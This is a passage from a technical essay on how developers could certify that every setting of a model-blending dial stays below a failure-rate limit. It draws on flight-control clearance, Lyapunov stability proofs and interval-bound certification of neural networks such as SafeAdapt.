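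Suppose the limit is 5%, L is 0.2, and the failure rate is 1% up to λ = 0.8 and then rises steadily to 4.5% at λ = 1. The smallest margin is half a percentage point, so an evenly spaced sweep needs steps of 0.05, or 21 settings. But tests at 0.2, 0.6 and about 0.907 would be enough. The first two each show that a stretch 0.4 wide is below the limit, and the third covers the rest. The developer can't know the best places to test in advance, but the Piyavskii-Shubert method gets closer to them by always testing next where the failure rate could be highest, given the earlier results.

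The saving disappears if the failure rate is just below the limit everywhere. Bachoc and colleagues show that flat functions are the hardest to certify, because only a fine grid can rule out a narrow peak between the tests. They also assume that each test gives the exact value, but a failure rate measured on a few thousand prompts has sampling error, which reduces the margin.

Without L, a search can still look for bad settings. Aircraft engineers do this to show that a flight control system is safe at all the speeds and heights at which the aircraft will fly. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on COFCLUO, a research project that involved Airbus, describes the usual methods as mainly grids and random sampling. The project added computer searches for the worst case. A violation found by such a search is definite, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist unless the search is certain to reach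 the worst case.

In *Flight Control System Validation Using Global Nonlinear Optimisation Algorithms*, Forssell and Hydén describe a grid of tests that missed the worst point. They simulated a fighter aircraft with a system meant to stop the pilot from overloading it. One measure was the highest angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, during a demanding manoeuvre. Their grid combined five speeds and six heights with extreme values of five uncertain quantities, such as the aircraft's mass. In 2,160 simulations, the highest angle was 30.1°, at Mach 0.4 and 3,000 metres.

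They then used two search methods that try many points and concentrate on the most promising ones. One found 33.3° after 737 simulations, and the other found 33.2° after 392. Both points were at about Mach 0.44 and 2,200 metres, between the speeds and heights in the grid. At the 33.3° point, all five uncertain quantities had the same extreme values as at the grid's worst point, so the extra 3.2° came entirely from moving to a flight condition between those in the grid.

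With nine more uncertain quantities, including errors in the aircraft's sensors, a search found 38.0° in 716 simulations. Forssell and Hydén didn't attempt a grid for this case, which would have taken 491,520 simulations even with only two extreme values for each of the fourteen quantities.

Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite also applied such a search to a gain-scheduled controller. In *Nonlinear robustness analysis of flight control laws for highly augmented aircraft*, they searched continuous regions of the flight envelope for the controller's worst behaviour. But a search can settle on one bad region and miss another. *Clustering in Optimisation-Based FCS Clearance* (2024) describes this problem and an existing remedy, which is to divide the envelope into slices so that the search has to explore each one.

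An AI developer could similarly combine the methods by sweeping the whole dial, then searching separately between each pair of tested settings. Failure counts would give the search little guidance, because they may be zero at nearly every setting. The probability that the model gives to a fixed set of harmful answers would work better, since it can rise before any harmful answer appears in a test. The developer should then measure the worst setting's failure rate on new prompts. The search tends to pick settings that happened to do badly on the old prompts, so the old result would probably overstate the failure rate.

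### Blends of three or more models

The earlier formula for the number of settings in a full grid also applies to blends of several models. The table gives the results for three of the step sizes calculated above.

| Models in the blend | Steps of 0.2 | Steps of 0.02 | Steps of 0.00125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 51 | 801 |
| 3 | 21 | 1,326 | 321,201 |
| 4 | 56 | 23,426 | about 86 million |
| 5 | 126 | 316,251 | about 17 billion |

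At 3,000 prompts per setting, even the 1,326 settings for three models in steps of 0.02 would require almost four million answers.

Random sampling needs only 299 settings for a 95% chance of hitting any given region that fills 1% of the range, however many models there are. But a region of a given width fills less of the range as the number of models grows. With three models, a triangle with sides a tenth as long as those of the full range fills 1% of it. With five models, the corresponding region fills only 0.01%, and the same chance of hitting it takes about 30,000 random settings.

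### Offering only tested settings

A developer can avoid the question of untested settings by offering a fixed list of settings instead of a continuous dial. Testing eleven settings against a limit of 0.1% would take 33,000 answers in total if all of them have to pass, or 59,000 if the developer wants to keep whichever settings pass. Neither calculation uses L or K, and a cliff between two listed settings does no harm because customers can't select the settings in between.

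The procedure in *Learn then Test* produces such a list. It can also apply several limits at once, so a developer could require each setting to be both helpful enough and safe enough. The list may be short or even empty, particularly if the limit is strict and there are few prompts. A system that chooses λ automatically, like DAMI, could round its choice to the nearest listed setting, but the developer would still need to test the rule that makes the choice.

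Many users would lose little by choosing only from listed settings. With steps of 0.1, nobody is more than 0.05 from the setting they want, and over much of the range they might not notice the difference. The loss is greatest where behaviour changes quickly. In the Qwen3-4B blends by Wu's group, nearly all of the switch to writing a separate reasoning section on competition maths happened between λ = 0.4 and 0.6. A user who wanted that section in a quarter of answers could get it only if the developer had listed the right setting in that range.

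The developer can add settings there, but each one requires 3,000 to 6,000 more answers, and the whole list has to be tested again after either parent is retrained. Users lose more when there are several objectives, because a list in steps of 0.1 has 66 settings for three objectives and 1,001 for five. A developer would probably offer only a selection, so some users would have to accept a balance quite far from the one they wanted.

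## Proofs that cover every setting in a range

A developer who wants to sell a continuous dial instead of a list of settings needs an argument that covers the untested settings. Control engineers have long had such arguments for their own systems, and researchers have recently produced similar proofs for small neural networks.

### One measure that always falls

To prove that disturbances die out, engineers often use a Lyapunov function. This is a single number V that measures a disturbance's size, much as energy measures how far a pendulum is from rest. For a linear system x′ = Ax, the usual choice is V = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive for every disturbance. V then changes at the rate

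V′ = xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x

If V′ is negative for every disturbance, the system is stable.

V′ is linear in A, so if A(λ) = (1 − λ)A₀ + λA₁, then V′ at setting λ is the weighted average of its values at the two endpoints. If V decreases under both endpoint systems, it also decreases under every blend of them. Engineers call such a V a common Lyapunov function, and the argument works for any number of endpoint systems.

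The proof also holds when λ changes while the system is running. V falls under every blend, so it keeps falling however fast λ changes, even if λ jumps from one end of the range to the other.

The two controllers from the earlier example of an unstable blend had these closed-loop matrices, with a = 4:

λ = 0: [[−1, a], [0, −1]]

λ = 1: [[−1, 0], [a, −1]]

The simplest candidate for P is the identity matrix, which gives V = x₁² + x₂². Under either controller,

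V′ = −2x₁² − 2x₂² + 2ax₁x₂

Since 2x₁x₂ ≤ x₁² + x₂², V′ ≤ −(2 − a)V. When 0 ≤ a < 2, V therefore decreases under both controllers, which certifies stability across the whole range between them. When a = 4, the midpoint is unstable. A common Lyapunov function would guarantee that the midpoint is stable, so none exists.

In this example, a certificate exists whenever every blend is stable, but that isn't true in general. Freezing Markus and Yamabe's rotating matrix at different moments gives a family of stable systems whose blends are all stable too. But disturbances grow when the matrix keeps rotating, so the family can't have a common Lyapunov function. The lack of a certificate therefore doesn't prove that any fixed setting is unsafe.

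### Designing for the whole range

Engineers can also build the proof into the design. In linear parameter-varying design, the plant's equations depend on a quantity p, such as airspeed, that the controller can measure. Engineers search for a controller and a Lyapunov function V together, and require V to fall at every value of p.

This gives infinitely many conditions, but if the equations depend linearly on p, the averaging argument reduces them to conditions at the corners of the range. There are two corners for one quantity and 2ⁿ for n independent quantities.

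Leith and Leithead point out that the real combinations of variables such as speed and height may not fill a simple shape, so engineers enclose them in a larger one, and the controller then has to handle combinations that never occur. They add that requiring one V for the whole range rules out some controllers that would have been stable, including some that might have performed better. Engineers can relax this requirement by letting P vary with p, but they then have to limit how fast p changes.

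Where the corner argument doesn't apply, engineers check the conditions on a fine grid of values. This leaves the values between grid points unchecked, and Leith and Leithead found little guidance on how to space the points. Gridding also becomes impractical with more than three or four quantities.

Pakmehr, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2012), in *Gain Scheduling Control of Gas Turbine Engines*, looked for a common Lyapunov function for a small engine that drives a propeller. They designed controller gains at five operating points, from idle (7 newtons of thrust) to full thrust (256 newtons), and interpolated linearly between them. They approximated the controlled engine with linear equations at 20 conditions, half steady and half in transition, and used software to find one P for all 20. In simulation, the engine went smoothly from idle to cruise and back.

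A valid P would cover every blend of the 20 linear systems. It would cover the engine model only if the model also matched one of those blends at every other condition, which Pakmehr's group assume.

The printed P also seems to be wrong, because V rises at first for some disturbances with the published matrices and gains for idle. This may be a misprint, and the engine could still be stable, since another P might work. One advantage of a certificate is that a reader can check it with arithmetic, without an engine.

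### Interpolating without losing stability

When a straight-line blend of two controllers is unstable, Stilwell and Rugh's method can provide a stable path between them. The method gives each controller its own Lyapunov function and interpolates those functions as well.

Let W be the inverse of P. The stability condition then says that AW + WAᵀ must be negative definite, which is linear in W and in the product AW. Interpolating these two separately therefore preserves it:

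A(λ) = [(1 − λ)A₀W₀ + λA₁W₁] · [(1 − λ)W₀ + λW₁]⁻¹

For the two controllers with a = 4, suitable choices are W₀ = [[16, 0], [0, 1]] and W₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 16]]. At the midpoint, the straight-line blend is [[−1, 2], [2, −1]], whose larger eigenvalue is +1. The new path gives [[−1, 0.24], [0.24, −1]] there, whose larger eigenvalue is −0.76, the highest at any setting on the path. The two ends are unchanged.

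The new path is stable because it shrinks the effect of each quantity on the other from 2 to 0.24. A designer who wanted that effect would no longer get it from the controllers in the middle. Leith and Leithead similarly report that Stilwell and Rugh's guarantee makes the design somewhat conservative.

Proofs of this type can cover more than stability. Cheng and Ugrinovskii (2015), in *Gain-scheduled Leader-follower Tracking Control for Interconnected Parameter Varying Systems*, study linked systems that follow a leader. They check matrix conditions at several operating points, then interpolate the controllers in a way that limits the total tracking error and control effort.

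### Certified regions of weights

For neural networks, the closest equivalent is a proof about a region of weights. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, wanted to let developers keep training a model without losing a property it already has. They define a locally invariant domain as a connected set T of weights that contains the current weights θ and satisfies

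E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

Here φ measures how badly the model with weights θ′ does on an example x whose correct answer is y, and E is the average over all such examples. In the experiments φ is the error, so the left side is a failure rate. The definition therefore has the same form as a claim that r(λ) ≤ ε at every setting λ, but it covers a region of weights instead of a range of settings.

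If the model passes, a region that contains only θ would qualify, but it would allow no further training. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore look for the largest region they can certify. Searching over all possible shapes is intractable, so they use boxes, which give each weight its own lower and upper limit.

They check a box with interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a range. For example, a detector that computes v · relu(wx) should raise an alarm at x = 1, which requires an output of at least 0.8. If w can be anywhere from 0.95 to 1 and v anywhere from 0.9 to 1, the hidden value is between 0.95 and 1. The output is then between 0.855 and 1, so every detector in the box raises the alarm. For a larger network, the calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the model once.

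The search for a large box maximizes

size of T + μ(δ − bound on the failure rate in T)

where μ is a price for breaking the limit. The search alternates between adjusting the box and adjusting μ, which rises while the box breaks the limit. Accuracy changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimize, so the search uses the probability of the correct answer instead. The final certificate uses accuracy itself.

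The largest box isn't necessarily the most useful, because as the search continued, it mostly widened the limits on weights that hardly affected the output. Elmecker-Plakolm's group therefore saves several boxes during the search and chooses among them later.

### One set of examples for every model in the region

The average over all possible examples is unknown, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it from N examples and leave a margin for sampling error. To have confidence 1 − β, the bound on those examples must be at most

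δ − √(ln(1/β)/(2N))

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, which is too much for a limit of 0.1%.

The zero-failure rule from the previous section is more precise here. A prompt counts as a failure unless the interval calculation proves that every model in the box answers it safely. If none of 3,000 prompts fails, the developer can say with 95% confidence that every model in the box has a failure rate below 0.1%. This takes no more prompts than testing one setting, and the developer doesn't need to know how fast the failure rate changes. The developer must not have used any of these prompts to choose the box.

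*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses the same calculation to bound how much the loss on one example can differ between any two networks in a region. If tight enough, such bounds could supply the missing limit on how fast a model's behaviour changes with λ.

### Results on images and hate speech

Elmecker-Plakolm's group trained a small network with two convolutional layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network learned the digits in pairs while its weights stayed inside certified boxes. In one test, it reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. When the researchers used examples from that task to choose which weights to leave free, and froze the other 82.5%, accuracy rose to 73%. The results had a standard deviation of at least 15 points. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds with certification and 16 seconds without it.

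The 20% result also matters for dials. A dial is useful only if its two parents behave differently, and a certified box around the first parent may not contain any model different enough to serve as the second.

For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, they certified only the classifier at the end of a frozen network. In one version of the experiment, the guaranteed accuracy was lower than the measured accuracy of competing uncertified methods, which is expected because the guarantee is a worst-case figure.

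They did the same for hate speech, using text representations from five existing models. They certified a minimum accuracy on one collection of comments and then adapted the classifier to five other collections. Accuracy on the new collections was sometimes slightly lower than without the restriction, and sometimes matched or exceeded that of an uncertified baseline.

Blends of such classifiers are an easy case. If two linear classifiers use the same frozen network, the gap between the correct answer's score and any other score changes linearly with λ. An example that both parents get right is therefore right at every setting, and

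r(λ) ≤ r(0) + r(1)

If a blend changes only the final layer and its two parents each fail on 0.5% of examples, the blend fails on at most 1%. This argument doesn't need a box, but it doesn't hold if the blend also changes earlier layers.

### Two parents in one box

A box is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If both parents lie in one certified box, so does every blend of them. This also holds for soups with any number of parents, so the number of settings to check no longer grows rapidly as the developer adds models.

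Two separate boxes don't give this guarantee. The earlier detector with two hidden units had one parent that used only the first unit and another that used only the second. Suppose a box around the first parent contains every setting with w₁ and v₁ between 0.9 and 1, and w₂ and v₂ between 0 and 0.1. The output at x = 1 is at least 0.81, so every detector in the box raises the alarm. The same is true of the mirror-image box around the second parent. But the line between the parents is outside both boxes between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, and the detector fails between about λ = 0.113 and λ = 0.887.

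*Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (2026) deals with the same problem in federated learning, where several parties train models separately and then combine them. It certifies regions of weights for each party, but warns that a combined region may be unsafe even if each party's regions are safe, so each combined region needs a new check.

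If the two boxes overlap, the developer can use a path that runs from the first parent to a point in the overlap, bends there, and continues to the second parent. Every model on that path is certified, even if the straight line between the parents leaves both boxes.

One box around both parents can also be too crude to prove a property that holds for every blend, because it contains many models that aren't on the line. Suppose the two-unit detector needs an output of only 0.4 to raise the alarm. Every blend then passes, since the lowest output is 0.5. But the smallest box around both parents allows every weight to range from 0 to 1, so it includes a network that always outputs 0.

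Cutting the dial into pieces solves this. Between λ = a and λ = b, the weights of the first unit stay between 1 − b and 1 − a, and those of the second between a and b. The output is therefore at least

(1 − b)² + a²

With ten pieces of width 0.1, this bound is never below 0.41, which certifies every setting from 0 to 1. With five pieces, it falls to 0.32 in the middle piece, and the proof fails. Ten interval calculations take about as much computing as forty ordinary runs, but the ordinary runs would leave the settings between them unchecked.

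Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also mention zonotopes, shapes made from a central point and a list of directions in which it can move, but they work out the details only for boxes. A straight line between two parents is a zonotope with one direction, so a method that followed this direction through the network could ignore most of the irrelevant models in the box.

*Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) provides a different kind of certificate for merged models. When a developer learns the blend's proportions from a small set of examples, the certificate limits how much worse the merged model can do on new examples than on those. The guarantee covers average error after the proportions have been learned, not the worst blend in a range.

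### SafeAdapt

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies certified boxes to policies that act over many steps. The method needs a function that labels an action as unsafe if it could lead directly to an unsafe state. In Frozen Lake, one of the test environments, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and moving towards a neighbouring hole is unsafe. A policy counts as safe if its most probable action is safe in every state where at least one action is unsafe.

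The most probable action is hard to optimize directly, so they use the total probability of the safe actions instead. If a state has M safe actions and their total probability exceeds M/(1 + M), then at least one of them has a probability above 1/(1 + M). The unsafe actions have a total probability below 1/(1 + M), so the most probable action must be safe. The threshold is 1/2 for one safe action and 3/4 for three.

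SafeAdapt lists every state that has an unsafe action and finds a box of weights in which the policy exceeds the threshold in all of those states. It then trains the policy on a new task, and after each training step it moves any weight that has left the box back to the nearest limit. The table compares the result with ordinary fine-tuning and with EWC, which penalizes changes to important weights. All the numbers are averages for the original task after training on the new one.

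| Measure on the original task | Fine-tuning | EWC | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 lake: safe choices in critical states | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| 4×4 lake: runs without an unsafe action | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| 8×8 lake: safe choices in critical states | 49% | 79% | 100% |
| 8×8 lake: runs without an unsafe action | 0% | 12% | 100% |
| 5×5 grid with poisoned apples: safe choices in critical states | 93% | 93% | 100% |

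On the new tasks, SafeAdapt did as well as ordinary fine-tuning except on the 8×8 lake, where it reached the goal in 88% of cases instead of 100%. The guarantee covers only the original task, so the proof doesn't apply to a new map where the holes have moved.

Anisimov and colleagues' method suggests a way to build a certified dial, although they don't blend policies themselves. A developer could train one parent for each end of the dial and keep both inside the same box. Every blend would then choose a safe action in every state of the original task. The setting could change during a run, because the proof covers each state separately, regardless of how the agent got there.

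### The distance to language models

Anisimov and colleagues' larger network has about 73,000 weights, calculated from the layer sizes they report. Qwen3-4B, one of the smaller models in the blending experiments, has roughly 55,000 times as many. The MNIST network probably had at most tens of thousands of weights.

Depth is as much of an obstacle as size, because interval bounds get looser with each layer. Suppose a unit sums 2,500 inputs, each uncertain by ±0.01, with weights of 0.02 or −0.02. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel and the sum typically changes by about 0.01. Interval arithmetic must allow for every error pushing the sum in the same direction, so it gives ±0.5. After another such layer, it gives ±25.

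Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that changes to early layers widen the final bounds most. In a deep network, a useful certificate may therefore have to keep the early layers almost fixed. Other methods give tighter bounds but take more computation. One of them, CROWN, carries linear formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) adapts CROWN to networks with uncertain weights.

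Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that checking a box of weights exactly is, in general, about as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers. This is true even for very narrow boxes and for networks without non-linear steps. It is hard because uncertain weights in different layers multiply one another.

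Interpolating between two parent models is simpler because λ is the only unknown. For a fixed input and a network whose only activation function is ReLU, the output is a piecewise polynomial in λ, with pieces like the detector's (1 − λ)² + λ². A program could in principle find and check every piece, but a deep network might have a great many, and softmax is again an obstacle for language models.

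Conditioned policies would be easier to certify if λ entered the network only as an extra input. The weights would then be constant, and checking every λ would be an ordinary verification problem over a range of inputs, which existing tools can solve for small networks. In Panacea and LambdaMix, however, λ scales adapters inside the network, so verification has to cover a range of weights. Nobody seems to have published a certificate that covers the whole range of λ for a conditioned language model.

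The neural-network proofs are also hard to apply to chatbots because they cover only classification accuracy or safe actions in a finite list of states. Nobody can list a chatbot's states, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ texts of just ten tokens. A single token can rarely be labelled unsafe, because the harm usually lies in the answer as a whole. SafeAdapt also assumes that the policy always takes its most probable action, whereas chatbots usually choose tokens at random.

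Developers might be able to prove a narrower property first. For example, they could try to prove that, on each of 3,000 dangerous prompts, the most probable first token begins a refusal at every setting. Such a proof would rule out some sudden failures between tested settings, although a model that starts to refuse can still go on to give a harmful answer.

### Why training at random settings proves nothing

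In linear parameter-varying control design, engineers start from a condition that must hold at every value in a range, and the structure of the equations lets them check it at a finite number of corners of that range. Panacea's training also aims to cover every setting, drawing a new preference at random at each step, but it lowers the average loss over the settings it draws without requiring a condition to hold at all of them.

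A narrow failure barely changes that average, so training provides little pressure to correct it. If the failure covers a hundredth of the range, only about 50 of 5,000 training steps would use a setting where it occurs, and few of those might include a prompt that triggers it. Training on such settings probably makes them safer, but it gives no guarantee about the worst one.

A developer could try to combine the two approaches by training against the interval bound over a short stretch around each random setting, instead of the loss at that setting alone. This can be difficult. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that in InterContiNet, an earlier method that trains with ranges of weights, the ranges tended to collapse and the calculations were numerically unstable. Even if such training succeeded, the developer would still have to compute the certificate on the finished model.
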